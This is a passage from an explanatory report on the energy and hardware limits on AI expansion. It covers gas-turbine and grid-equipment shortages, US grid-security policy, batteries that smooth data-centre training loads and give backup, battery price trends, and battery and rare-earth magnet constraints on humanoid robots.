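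Lovins (2025), a long-standing advocate of energy efficiency, doubts such forecasts. He recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry expected information technology to need half the country's electricity by 2020, but the actual share was a small fraction of that. He warns that companies could waste more than $100 billion on unneeded capacity. His warning that efficiency could curb demand has so far been wrong for AI, because developers have used cheaper computation to train and run larger models. But this history, including the slump in turbine sales that followed the last boom around 2000, helps to explain why turbine makers are expanding more slowly than their customers would like.

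### RAND's list of vulnerable equipment

*Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), by the American policy research organisation RAND, examines how interruptions in the supply of electrical equipment could affect AI. RAND listed 220 components that a leading AI data centre depends on. Of these, 113 are on the grid side of the electricity meter, with 61 for generation and 52 for transmission. The other 107 are on the data centre's side, including 44 for backup power.

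RAND then gave each critical component a combined vulnerability score. The score rises when few suppliers control a market, and also reflects the number of importers, how much trade fluctuates and whether imports are falling. Generation equipment generally scored as more vulnerable than transmission equipment. The most vulnerable generation equipment included steam and gas turbines, solar panel parts and wells for geothermal plants. Large transformers, circuit breakers and conductors were among the most vulnerable transmission equipment.

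The score measures the risk of an interruption, not how long buyers have to wait today. It relies on customs categories that often fit badly. The category used for geothermal wells, for example, covers drilling and production platforms. Falling imports can indicate either a shortage or rising domestic production. The ranking is therefore better for deciding which markets to watch than for predicting which part will run out first.

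RAND compared several scenarios with a base case in which no further delays occur. Interruptions to important generating equipment on the grid side would reduce available net capacity in 2030 by about 7% to 31%. Interruptions to batteries at data centres would reduce effective capacity by about 8%. RAND calls the scenarios illustrative and gives them no probabilities, so the 31% figure is an estimate of what a serious interruption could do, not a forecast for 2030.

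RAND recommends more detailed trade data, standard designs that more factories could make, and possibly reserves of the most important parts. A reserve of large transformers would be harder to set up than one of helium or gallium, because a transformer built for one substation may not fit another.

### Executive Order 14421

Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) estimates that Chinese manufacturers make 70–90% of essential grid components. American officials fear that China could cut off supplies or use hidden access to digital equipment to disrupt the grid.

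On 26 August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign grid equipment in Executive Order 14421, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026). The order lets the energy secretary block the purchase, import or installation of equipment connected with certain foreign governments if the secretary finds an undue risk of sabotage, remote interference or interrupted supply. These governments include those under an American arms embargo, such as China's. The order covers transformers, turbines, generators, circuit breakers, batteries and inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current for the grid, but it excludes local distribution networks.

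The order isn't a general ban (Fox Business, *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment*), and the secretary can approve suppliers in advance. The Energy Department has until 24 December 2026 to publish the rules. Until it does, a developer awaiting a Chinese transformer does not know whether it will be allowed to install it. The secretary can also require the removal of equipment already in use, after considering whether replacements are available.

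How much the order delays AI will depend on how the department treats simple equipment. A transformer without digital controls offers little opportunity for remote attack, less than an inverter connected to the internet. A commentary from Carnegie Mellon University argues for treating the two differently and warns that treating the whole supply chain as one emergency would paralyse construction. Strict rules would probably make the grid safer in the long run, but in 2027 and 2028 they would send more buyers to the non-Chinese factories that already have the longest queues.

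### Why leaving the grid does not avoid the queue

Developers can build their own power plants instead of waiting for the grid. xAI, now part of SpaceX, used gas turbines to help get its first 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis running in 122 days. For its Colossus 2 data centre, it put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

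On-site power avoids the connection study and the wait for new transmission lines, but not the turbine shortage, because off-grid developers order from the same factories as electricity companies. A site with no grid connection may need more turbines than a grid would need to supply it, because it can't share reserve capacity with other customers. If it draws 1 gigawatt from ten 100-megawatt turbines, it needs at least one more to keep running while a turbine is out for maintenance, and probably two in case another fails at the same time.

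Developers reduce the problem by using equipment that electricity companies buy less often, such as small turbines, piston engines and fuel cells. Small machines usually burn more gas per unit of electricity than a large plant that also uses its exhaust heat, and they can cause serious local air pollution. Many developers plan to use these machines only until their sites are connected to the grid.

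### Paying to get ahead

Ostrovsky argues that companies that can afford AI chips can probably afford power too, and the costs support this. The average price of gas generation rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt within six months, according to EPRI's figures. A data centre with a gigawatt of servers needs 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts of generation, so its power plant now costs about $4 billion, compared with $44 billion for the data centre itself. The price rise added at most 3% to the combined cost.

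A gigawatt site costs about $8 billion a year, excluding electricity, and most of that is for hardware that loses value whether or not it runs. If the chips are already installed, paying an extra $1 billion to get power two months sooner would save the developer money.

Buyers can pay for an earlier delivery slot, a used turbine or a less efficient machine that is available now, but the total supply cannot increase until factories expand. AI companies could still get more turbines by outbidding other buyers, who use most of the supply. At the rate worked out above, AI capacity would grow by about 24 gigawatts in 2026. Supplying all of that from new gas plants would take about a quarter of the turbines ordered in 2025. Electricity companies would then have to wait longer or use something else, as hospitals and laboratories did during the helium shortage. A year later, AI would need more than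 40 gigawatts, and there would be fewer other buyers to outbid.

So far, power shortages seem to have affected where and how companies build data centers more than how much computing they install. If electricity had been the main limit in 2026, unused chips would have piled up, but in October TSMC was satisfied with US power supplies, and the largest sites kept growing. SemiAnalysis expects the US to add less than 10 gigawatts of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027, so power could still become a tighter limit than chips before the new turbine factories reach full output.

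### Which power sources can help by 2030

AI companies have signed contracts for almost every way of generating electricity. The table gives one example of each main type.

| Source | Buyer and project | Promised date | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Meta: three plants in Louisiana, about 2,260 megawatts | 2028–2029 | State approval, August 2025 |
| Solar | Google: solar farm and batteries beside a data centre in Haskell County, Texas | 2026–2027 | Under construction, December 2025 |
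| Enhanced geothermal | Google: 115 megawatts from Fervo Energy in Nevada | About 2030 | State approval, 2025 |
| Small reactor | Google: 50 megawatts from Kairos Power in Tennessee | 2030 | Federal construction permit, November 2024 |
| Fusion | Microsoft: 50 megawatts from Helion in Washington State | 2028 | Start of construction, July 2025 |

Before 2030, gas will probably supply most of the new round-the-clock power for AI data centres, because the technology is proven and American gas is plentiful. Companies that ordered turbines by 2025 can expect them before the end of the decade. Later buyers will have to use smaller machines or take over another buyer's place in the queue.

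Solar is the other source that can grow quickly, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists solar with batteries alongside off-grid gas as a fast way to add power. Factories make panels in huge numbers, and a solar farm needs no turbine. But panels in a sunny place average only about a quarter of their rated power, so supplying a constant gigawatt takes about 4 gigawatts of panels and enough storage for the night. Most batteries on the grid run down within a few hours. Solar also depends heavily on inverters, batteries and panels from China, and Executive Order 14421 covers the inverters and batteries. In practice, solar will probably be used to save fuel at sites that also have gas or a grid connection.

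Enhanced geothermal plants pump water through cracks that engineers have opened in hot, dry rock. They produce steady power and use drilling methods from the oil and gas industry, which has plenty of rigs and workers. Fervo's pilot plant has supplied the Nevada grid since 2023, but it produces only 3.5 megawatts. The company is building a much larger plant in Utah, where it plans to have 500 megawatts by 2028. If it succeeds, geothermal could supply some data centres in the western United States by 2030, though it would remain a small part of the total.

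Small reactors are meant to be cheaper because factories could make most of their parts in series, but that saving appears only after a company has built several. The first ones still need a licence and, in many designs, special fuel, and they depend on suppliers that have never made the parts before. In 2023, NuScale and a group of Utah towns cancelled what would have been the first American plant of this type after its expected cost rose steeply. Kairos's 2030 date leaves little room for delay, and its agreement with Google reaches 500 megawatts only by 2035.

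Fusion power, which comes from joining light atomic nuclei, is promised sooner than the small reactor, but its date has a much weaker basis. When Microsoft signed its contract with Helion in 2023, no fusion machine had supplied electricity to a grid. Even if the geothermal, reactor and fusion projects in the table all open on time, together they will provide 215 megawatts, about a fifth of the power the New Carlisle data centre can already use.

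## Batteries in data centres

A battery can change when a data centre draws power from the grid and how abruptly that draw rises and falls, but it generates no electricity, so it cannot replace a gas turbine or a reactor. Data centres use batteries to smooth the power swings of AI training, which takes seconds of storage, and to get through the hours when the grid is short of capacity, which takes about four hours. Some plans would also use them to run data centres on solar power overnight, which takes about 14 hours.

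A battery's power, in megawatts, is how fast it can deliver electricity, and its energy, in megawatt-hours, is how much it can hold. A battery that delivers 100 megawatts and holds 400 megawatt-hours lasts four hours at full output.

### When thousands of processors pause together

In a large training run, each processor works on its share of a step and then stops to exchange results with the others, because the next step depends on all the results. *EasyRider*, a Stanford University paper (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), reports that an H100 processor's power falls by about 80% almost at once while it communicates. A job with 50,000 processors might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while communicating. This swing repeats every few seconds. Other swings come with less warning, when the job saves a copy of its progress, restarts or hits a fault.

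Older data centres rarely had large swings in power demand, because they ran millions of small jobs whose ups and downs cancelled out. Answering users' questions also produces a smoother load than training does, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, a review of storage methods by Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026).

Power plants cannot follow such fast changes. Even a quick gas turbine changes its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, so it would need one and a half to three minutes to match a 28-megawatt drop, and by then the processors would have resumed and paused many times. A large grid can absorb 28 megawatts, but the swings grow with the size of the training run and can reach hundreds of megawatts. The rhythm of the swings also matters, because turbines and power lines have natural frequencies at which they vibrate. Jensen and colleagues cite a disturbance in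 2019 that oscillated once every four seconds and affected generators hundreds of miles away.

Data centres can also disconnect from the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia led many of them to switch to backup power at the same moment, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand. Grid operators had to act quickly to keep the system stable. Texas's grid operator believes that losing 2,000 to 2,600 megawatts of demand this way could bring down the whole state's grid.

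### Capacitors, batteries and wasted work

Engineers have several ways to smooth load swings, and each suits a different timescale.

| Remedy | Swings it can smooth | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitors in the power supply | Up to about 60 milliseconds | They hold very little energy |
| Filter and battery at the rack | Milliseconds to about 30 seconds | Every rack or row needs its own |
| Battery at the site's substation | Seconds to hours | Swings still pass through the building's wiring |
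| Software that fills the gaps | Pauses within a training run | It wastes electricity |

Most data centres already have batteries in their uninterruptible power supplies, which take over for a few minutes if the grid fails. Manufacturers did not design these to charge and discharge every few seconds for months.

Software is the cheapest remedy to install because it needs no new equipment. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta's engineers wrote a command, "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup", that gave idle processors meaningless calculations to do. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a more refined version at a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 processors. They first considered software that would start the extra work whenever power use dropped, but it would have required major changes to Meta's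 training programs, and their power meters reacted too slowly. They instead chose a program that runs all the time.

This program can add nearly 800 watts of load per processor. It uses only numbers already inside the processor, so it takes no memory from the training job. It also times its own instructions. If they slow down, the training job must need the same circuits, so the program stops using them. In a training run that covered the whole data centre, the program eliminated the power swings caused by training and slowed the job by less than 3%.

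Meta therefore solved the problem at full scale without a battery, but its solution wastes electricity and time. SemiAnalysis estimates that the wasted electricity costs tens of millions of dollars a year for a gigawatt site. The lost time may cost more, because such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year and a slowdown of just under 3% wastes roughly $250 million of that.

Ardestani and colleagues also used software to get more computing out of a fixed power supply. A GB200 can draw 1,200 watts, but the last few hundred watts add little speed. The planners calculated that with a limit of 960 watts, the site could hold 86,000 processors instead of 74,000, and total output would be about 11% higher although each processor ran slightly slower. After measuring the real load, they raised the limit to 1,020 watts and gained another 2–3%. Adding chips can therefore make up for some of a shortage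 of electricity. The researchers describe power as a tighter limit on AI than the supply of processors, which makes sense for a site with a fixed 150 megawatts, even if chips limit the industry as a whole.

### How EasyRider works

EasyRider smooths the load with hardware at each rack of processors. A filter of coils and capacitors removes flickers shorter than about 50 milliseconds. A lithium battery handles longer changes: it charges when the rack's demand falls and discharges when demand rises. The control circuit follows a simple rule:

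change in grid draw per second = −β × power flowing into the battery.

β is the fastest change the grid operator allows, as a fraction of the rack's full power per second. The designers set it at 0.1. Suppose a rack at full power suddenly drops to 20%. The battery takes in the other 80%, so the grid at first sees no change. The grid draw then falls by 8% of full power in the first second and more slowly after that. The battery is still absorbing 29% of full power after 10 seconds, but only 4% after 30.

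The battery has to handle high power but store very little energy. In total, it absorbs as much energy as the rack uses in 8 seconds at full power. For a 100-kilowatt rack, that is 0.22 kilowatt-hours, about what a one-kilowatt heater uses in a quarter of an hour.

Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype and tested it with a published power record from a large training run and with a small language model on two old graphics processors. The prototype kept changes in grid draw below 10% of full power per second and removed the fast oscillations that can damage generators. In a short test, it used 19% less energy than software that filled the gaps, but the software needed 41 seconds to warm up, so the saving would probably be smaller over a training run of several weeks.

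Constant use should not wear the battery out quickly, because each power swing uses less than 1% of its capacity. An ageing model predicts that a battery smoothing an H100's swings would take about 60 years to lose a fifth of its capacity, or about ten years if the swings were deeper and more frequent. The evidence is weaker at larger scales, since modern AI racks draw more than ten times the prototype's power. Mathematically, a data centre stays within the limit if every rack does, but nobody has yet shown this with thousands of units.

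The parts cost 35 cents per watt, or $350 million for a gigawatt of racks. That is less than 1% of the cost of a gigawatt data centre. If the alternative is software that slows training by almost 3%, the equipment could pay for itself in under two years.

One large battery at the substation is simpler to buy but smooths the load less. Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*, cite a finding that such batteries offset only 40–60% of the fluctuations, and a manufacturer's report of 70% at one site. Part of the difficulty is that measurements reach the battery late. Alternating current in the United States completes a cycle in 17 milliseconds, so a 4-millisecond delay puts the battery's response a quarter of a cycle out of step. Lyu and colleagues designed a controller that estimates the present current from the late measurements.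 It worked well in detailed simulations, but they did not test it on a real data centre.

### Connecting before the grid is ready

A data centre that can run on batteries during the grid's few busiest hours may get its connection years earlier.

In a sales presentation to the Texas grid operator, Tesla (2025) said a data centre could either connect in five years, when grid upgrades are finished, or connect now and cut its demand 5% of the time. Several electricity companies, including PG&E in California, have begun to offer early connection on similar terms. Five per cent of a year is 438 hours, far more than the 22 hours in the national estimate described earlier, so the value of a battery depends on local conditions.

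The length of each interruption matters more than the yearly total. A four-hour battery can cover a hundred separate evenings, but not a heatwave that keeps the grid short of power for two days. The battery must also recharge between interruptions, which requires spare grid capacity. A one-gigawatt site that uses 4 gigawatt-hours in an evening and recharges over the next 12 hours draws an extra 333 megawatts, plus losses, during that time.

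Other heavy users of electricity buy batteries for similar reasons. In October 2025, the steelmaker Nucor got a 50-megawatt, 200-megawatt-hour battery at its Arizona mill, where it supports a new electric arc furnace (S&P Global, 2025). Burnand and Hitchcock (2026) argue in *The Storage Solution* that storage can add capacity to the grid quickly without the expense of new power plants or lines. This works where shortages last a few hours, but not where a region lacks electricity all day, because the battery then has no spare electricity to charge from.

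### The battery in Memphis

SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the largest battery known at an AI data centre. A satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. One Megapack holds up to 3.9 megawatt-hours and delivers up to 1.9 megawatts, according to Mediafax's *Elon Musk își alimentează supercomputerul AI cu baterii Tesla*. If all 720 have that capacity, together they hold about 2.8 gigawatt-hours.

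SpaceX gave a higher figure of 3.3 gigawatt-hours to the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional electricity supplier, in August. Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) notes that nobody has published a specification that would explain the difference. SpaceX may have added containers after July, or some containers may be a newer model that stores more energy.

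Epoch AI puts the power demand of the site's computing equipment at 946 megawatts. The battery could run that equipment alone for three hours if it stores 2.8 gigawatt-hours, or three and a half if it stores 3.3. Adding 14% for cooling and losses reduces the times to 2.6 and 3.1 hours.

Under its reported agreement with TVA, the site must be able to leave the grid for up to four hours on request. At full load that would take 4.3 gigawatt-hours, more than either estimate of the battery's size. SpaceX will therefore have to run gas turbines or reduce its computing during a full four-hour interruption. A battery of 2.8 gigawatt-hours could supply about 700 megawatts for four hours, leaving about 380 megawatts for the turbines. The gap will widen as the site grows. Two more buildings should raise its capacity to 1.7 gigawatts, according to Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects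 SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*.

Gas turbines, rather than the battery, got Colossus 2 started. In May 2026 the site had no grid power and ran on about 1.3 gigawatts of turbines, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. TVA connected it to the grid only at the end of November. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says the connection will provide almost a gigawatt, a figure TVA has not confirmed. Before the connection, the battery could smooth load swings and provide backup, but any energy it stored came from gas.

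### Running on sunlight overnight

A site that relies on solar power alone needs far more storage. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre gets no useful sunlight for 14 hours a day. It then needs

100 megawatts × 14 hours = 1,400 megawatt-hours.

Tesla's newest container, the Megapack 3, holds 5 megawatt-hours, according to Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025). The site would need 280 of them before losses, or about 295 if 5% of the energy is lost as heat during discharge. It would also need about 400 megawatts of solar panels. The whole Memphis battery, at 2.8 gigawatt-hours, could supply only 200 megawatts through such a night, about a fifth of Colossus 2's load.

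Enough batteries to run a 100-megawatt data centre for one night are affordable. At the 2026 average price of $89 per kilowatt-hour for racks of storage batteries, the 1,400 megawatt-hours needed would cost $125 million, or about 3% of the cost of the data centre. Installation, inverters and American tariffs add to that. But covering three dark winter days would take 7,200 megawatt-hours and about $640 million, and the battery would be fully used only a few times a year. Gas generators are a cheaper way to cover those days.

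### How batteries became cheap

Battery prices have roughly followed an experience curve, the regularity that the cost of a product falls by a similar percentage each time its total production doubles. The formula is

cost now = first cost × (total production now / first total production)^(−b).

Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, that factor is 0.8, so each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, which is within the range researchers usually estimate for lithium-ion batteries.

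The average lithium-ion pack cost $117 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, 92% less than in 2010 after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), which cites the research firm BloombergNEF. That implies packs cost nearly $1,500 per kilowatt-hour in 2010, in today's money. If the price falls 20% each time total production doubles, a 92% fall takes just over 11 doublings, or about 2,500 times as much total production.

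The curve does not prove that production alone made batteries cheaper, because research continued over the same years and lower prices increased sales. Each doubling of total production takes longer as the total grows, so prices should fall more slowly in future.

Prices can depart from the curve for a year or more. The average pack price in 2026 was 5% higher than in 2025, only the second yearly rise since BloombergNEF began its survey in 2010. Prices for storage racks rose by 23%, while those for electric car packs rose by 2%, to $104 per kilowatt-hour. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the overall increase to demand for storage and disruptions to trade. Packs cost $145 per kilowatt-hour in North America and $88 in China. BloombergNEF expects the average to fall again in 2027, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise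 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026).

AI companies contributed very little of the money behind this long fall in prices. Most of it came from buyers of phones, laptops and then cars, much as video-game players had paid for the development of graphics processors. The timing also helped AI companies, because electric cars sold less well in the United States than manufacturers had planned, which left spare capacity for making batteries. Fortune (2025) reported that battery makers were looking to the grid for growth instead. LG, SK On, General Motors and Tesla have since moved factory capacity from car batteries to storage, according to *BNEF：2026 年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Turbine makers had no comparable spare capacity when AI companies began to place large orders.

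Grid storage was a large industry by then. Jacobs reports in *US grid battery storage hits record, even as clean energy incentives* that the United States added 57 gigawatt-hours of storage in 2025, and that its entire stock less than a decade earlier was about half a gigawatt-hour. A data centre developer could therefore buy a standard product and hire experienced installers.

### Sodium and batteries that last for days

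Most new storage batteries use lithium iron phosphate, the cheapest lithium chemistry. Sodium-ion batteries work in much the same way but replace lithium with sodium, which is abundant and cheap. They store less energy per kilogram, but this matters much less in a stationary container than in a car or a robot.

Sodium-ion cells still cost more than lithium ones. Chinese sodium-ion cells averaged $80 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, compared with $58 for lithium iron phosphate cells worldwide, according to DonanımHaber's *Küresel batarya fiyatları 2026'da yükseldi*. If sodium-ion costs fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production and lithium prices stayed the same, one and a half doublings would close the gap. Cumulative production can double quickly while the industry is small. For data centres, the main benefit would be protection against a lithium shortage or price rise. Sodium-ion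 would not reduce dependence on China unless companies such as Peak Energy, an American developer of sodium storage, build a supply elsewhere.

Long-duration batteries would supply power on the dark winter days that make solar-only sites expensive. Doubling the hours a lithium battery lasts takes nearly twice as many cells. A flow battery stores its energy in tanks of liquid, so making it last longer requires only bigger tanks and more liquid. Iron-air batteries store energy by turning rust into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. Their materials are very cheap, but these batteries waste a much larger share of the electricity than lithium batteries do. Few of these systems have gone beyond pilot projects, so they are unlikely to affect where AI companies build data centres before 2030.

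### Could AI run short of batteries?

How much storage AI data centres need depends on what the batteries are used for. BloombergNEF expects the world to install 535 gigawatt-hours of storage in 2026 and 638 in 2027, according to pv magazine's *BNEF prognostiziert 209 Gigawatt neue Batteriespeicher-Leistung weltweit 2027* (2026). The table compares the 2026 forecast with the storage needed for 24 gigawatts of new AI capacity, the estimate used earlier for that year. The figure for smoothing is based on batteries like EasyRider's, which can empty in about 25 minutes.

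| If every new AI site used batteries for | Storage needed | Share of 2026 installations |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing load swings | 10 gigawatt-hours | 2% |
| Four-hour interruptions | 96 gigawatt-hours | 18% |
| Solar power through a 14-hour night | 336 gigawatt-hours | 63% |

Using batteries to smooth out power fluctuations will not strain the battery supply, and giving every site four-hour batteries would take a large but manageable number. Storage would become the limiting factor only if the whole industry moved to solar power, and battery factories could probably expand before developers could build that many solar farms.

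Buyers already have to plan ahead. In October 2026, Apollo Power of Taiwan ordered 260 Megapacks for delivery from the end of 2027, and its chairman said that supply was tight, according to Teslarati's *Taiwan power firm bets big on Tesla Megapacks*. That wait of a little over a year is still much shorter than the five years for a large gas turbine. Installation can also be quick, and Tesla's *Las Megas Keynote* gives a target of 20 working days for a gigawatt-hour.

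Politics could lengthen the wait, because China makes the cheapest batteries and the US government can now block their use on the American grid. However, the 8% loss of capacity in RAND's battery scenario is much smaller than the loss in its worst case for generating equipment.

Batteries are a way for most AI companies to get around the shortage of grid connections, but someone still has to generate the power. SpaceX is going ahead with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt gas plant for its Memphis data centres, despite its battery and its new connection to TVA.

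## Batteries and motors for robots

A robot has to carry its battery, so the battery's weight and size matter as much as its price. A data centre's batteries can weigh thousands of tonnes because they sit on the ground. A small battery limits how much physical work an AI model can do through a robot, but it doesn't make the model itself less capable.

### How long a robot can run

A robot's running time depends on three quantities:

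runtime = battery mass × energy per kilogram / average power.

The H2 Plus, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, is 1.82 metres tall and weighs about 70 kilograms. Its battery holds 972 watt-hours and lasts about three hours, so the robot draws 324 watts on average. Unitree doesn't give the battery's weight. If the pack stores 150 watt-hours per kilogram, a plausible figure for lithium-ion, it weighs about 6.5 kilograms:

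6.5 kilograms × 150 watt-hours per kilogram / 324 watts = 3 hours.

The H2 Plus's battery could be heavier, at 8.8 kilograms, if it stores only as much energy per kilogram as the pack in an older Unitree robot dog. That pack stores 111 watt-hours per kilogram, based on the weight and capacity in Unitree's *Go1 Robot Battery*.

Doubling the battery's energy per kilogram would let the H2 Plus run for six hours. Doubling the battery's weight instead would make the robot 9% heavier, and if its power use rose by the same share, it would run for 5.5 hours. Neither change alone would be enough for an eight-hour shift, and a humanoid's torso has little room for a second battery.

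The table compares the H2 Plus with NEO, a home robot from 1X, and with the Figure 03, whose battery capacity and runtime come from Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*.

| Robot | Battery (watt-hours) | Published runtime | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | 842 | 4 hours | 210 watts |
| H2 Plus | 972 | 3 hours | 324 watts |
| Figure 03 | 2,300 | 5 hours | 460 watts |

Hard physical work runs down a robot's battery faster. Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), a sales sheet for the Atlas humanoid, lists a battery life of four hours, or two with heavy lifting.

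*Leading the Pack* (Bergschneider, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a review of batteries for humanoids, estimates that a full shift of heavy work would take 10 to 20 kilowatt-hours. At 150 watt-hours per kilogram, even the lower figure means a 67-kilogram battery, nearly the weight of the whole H2 Plus. This rough estimate starts from the 1 to 3 kilowatt-hours that a human labourer's body uses in eight hours, then allows for robots being less efficient.

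### Swapping batteries and using cables

Factories can keep robots working longer without better cells by swapping batteries. Atlas walks to a charging station and changes its own battery in three minutes. When it lifts heavy loads, a battery lasts two hours and then takes an hour and a half to charge. Having one spare would let Atlas work 98% of the time instead of 57%, which would raise its output by about 70%.

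A battery with twice the energy takes twice as long to recharge from the same charger, so with better cells alone, a robot without a spare battery would still work only 57% of the time.

Faster charging lets a robot work more of the time. NEO needs six minutes of charging for each hour of use, so it could work about 91% of the time. In Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics*, an engineer explains that the company considered fast charging for Atlas but chose swapping batteries, partly because a whole fleet of fast-charging robots would draw a lot of power.

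A power cable removes the battery's time limit and lets some of the computers sit outside the robot's body. But the cable can get tangled and restricts how far the robot can move, so it mainly suits robots that stay in one place.

Swapping batteries has already worked in practice. Bergschneider and colleagues report that Figure's previous robot worked at BMW for 11 months, with battery changes during its 10-hour shifts. In November 2025, a humanoid from the Chinese company Agibot walked 106 kilometres over three days, probably with a battery change every few hours. Swapping works less well far from a charging station, for example in a collapsed building.

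### Solid-state cells in 2026

A solid-state cell replaces the flammable liquid between a battery's electrodes with a solid. This makes fires less likely and can allow electrodes that store more energy. *CATL pushes ahead with 20 Ah solid-state EV batteries* (Johnson, 2026) reports that CATL, the leading battery maker, has reached 20 ampere-hours per cell and is aiming for 500 watt-hours per kilogram. That target is about twice what good lithium-ion cells store today, so reaching it would roughly provide the doubling in the H2 Plus example.

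Mass production of solid-state batteries is probably several years away. Popa (2026) reports in *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030* that the Chinese government wants the first large-scale use by 2030 and that CATL rates the technology at only four out of nine. BYD plans its first solid-state car for 2027 and mass production for around 2030, according to Engadget's *BYD says its new solid-state EV battery tech is nearly ready*.

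Production of materials also suggests a slow start. China made 70 tonnes of sulfide electrolytes, the solid layer in many designs, in the first eight months of 2026, compared with a forecast of 360 tonnes for the whole year, according to SMM's *Solid‑State Batteries* (2026). Electrolyte factories used less than 6% of their capacity in August, so the main problem seems to be that cell makers are not ordering much yet.

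Robots could get solid-state batteries before most cars do, because their packs are small. At $100 per kilowatt-hour, NEO's battery costs about $84. Paying ten times as much would add around $760 to the price of the robot, which sells for $20,000 (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

The Chinese carmaker XPeng has completed small-scale production of a solid-state battery for its IRON humanoid, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Starts Small-Scale Production of Solid-State Battery for Humanoid Robots* (2026). But Playtech's *Robotul umanoid care seamănă izbitor cu un om primește o baterie revoluționară* notes that XPeng has not made clear whether the cells are fully solid or contain some liquid. XPeng plans to deliver the first robots to customers in 2027.

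### Why robot joints use rare-earth magnets

An electric motor turns because a magnetic field pushes on the current in its coils. Its torque, or turning force, is roughly proportional to the strength of the field times the current, while the heat in the coils grows with the square of the current. Cheap ferrite magnets are about a third as strong as magnets made with the rare-earth metal neodymium. A motor of the same size with ferrite magnets would need about three times the current for the same torque, and its coils would produce about nine times as much heat.

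A larger motor avoids the extra heat but adds weight. If the motor is in a robot's wrist, the elbow and shoulder have to carry that weight, so they need larger motors too. Cars have more room for motors, and Elon Musk has said that Tesla's cars generally do not need these magnets. Fortune reports that the arms of Tesla's Optimus humanoid need them because the motors there have to fit into a small space without overheating.

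China refines 92% of the world's rare earths, according to Fortune, and makes a similar share of rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot. By June, the Chinese authorities had received hundreds of applications, and companies were complaining of slow approvals.

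Musk said in April 2025 that China's export licences for magnets had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robots. China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used in weapons, according to The Standard's *Musk says Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots affected by China's export curbs*. There is little public evidence of how other robot makers were affected or how long the licences delayed Tesla.

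China announced much broader controls in October 2025, which also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. China has suspended these controls until 10 January 2027, but the April 2025 licences remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In late November, China also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States, until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

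The industry has kept growing despite the controls. Tesla started producing Optimus in August 2026, and Chinese companies should sell about 50,000 humanoids this year, more than three times as many as in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *The US Cannot Break China's Grip On Robotics*. Chinese robot makers can buy magnets at home without an export licence, so the controls mainly hurt their foreign rivals. American buyers can't easily avoid the problem by importing finished robots, because the United States has banned Chinese humanoids.

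### Do batteries and motors hold robots back most?

The world makes enough batteries and motors for far more robots than companies now build. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A million Figure 03 humanoids would use about 0.1% of the world's yearly battery production. Existing factories make enough precise motors for about 4.5 million humanoids a year, if humanoid makers bought all of them.

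The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Current reducer production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, 30 times the number made in 2025.

Most humanoids still can't do much useful work, which is the more serious problem. Denain and Rivière find that most buyers want them for research or marketing, and SemiAnalysis says Unitree's humanoids have a similar reputation. NEO can run for four hours, but Merritt reports that it still needs help with household chores. At a robot competition in Beijing in August 2026, humanoids had to shelve books and make beds. Some tripped and others were painfully slow, NDTV Profit reports, and a bigger battery would not have fixed either problem.

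The cause could be the robots' bodies or the software that controls them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 discussion in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR suspects the software. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, puts more weight on hands and durability. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. The human body also repairs itself and can work for decades, while a robot may need repairs after a few days.

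Touch sensors are improving. The optional hands for the H2 Plus have more than 1,000 sensing points in each fingertip, though a specification sheet can't show how long the sensors last or whether the software uses them well. Software can also make up for simple hands. Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with basic grippers.

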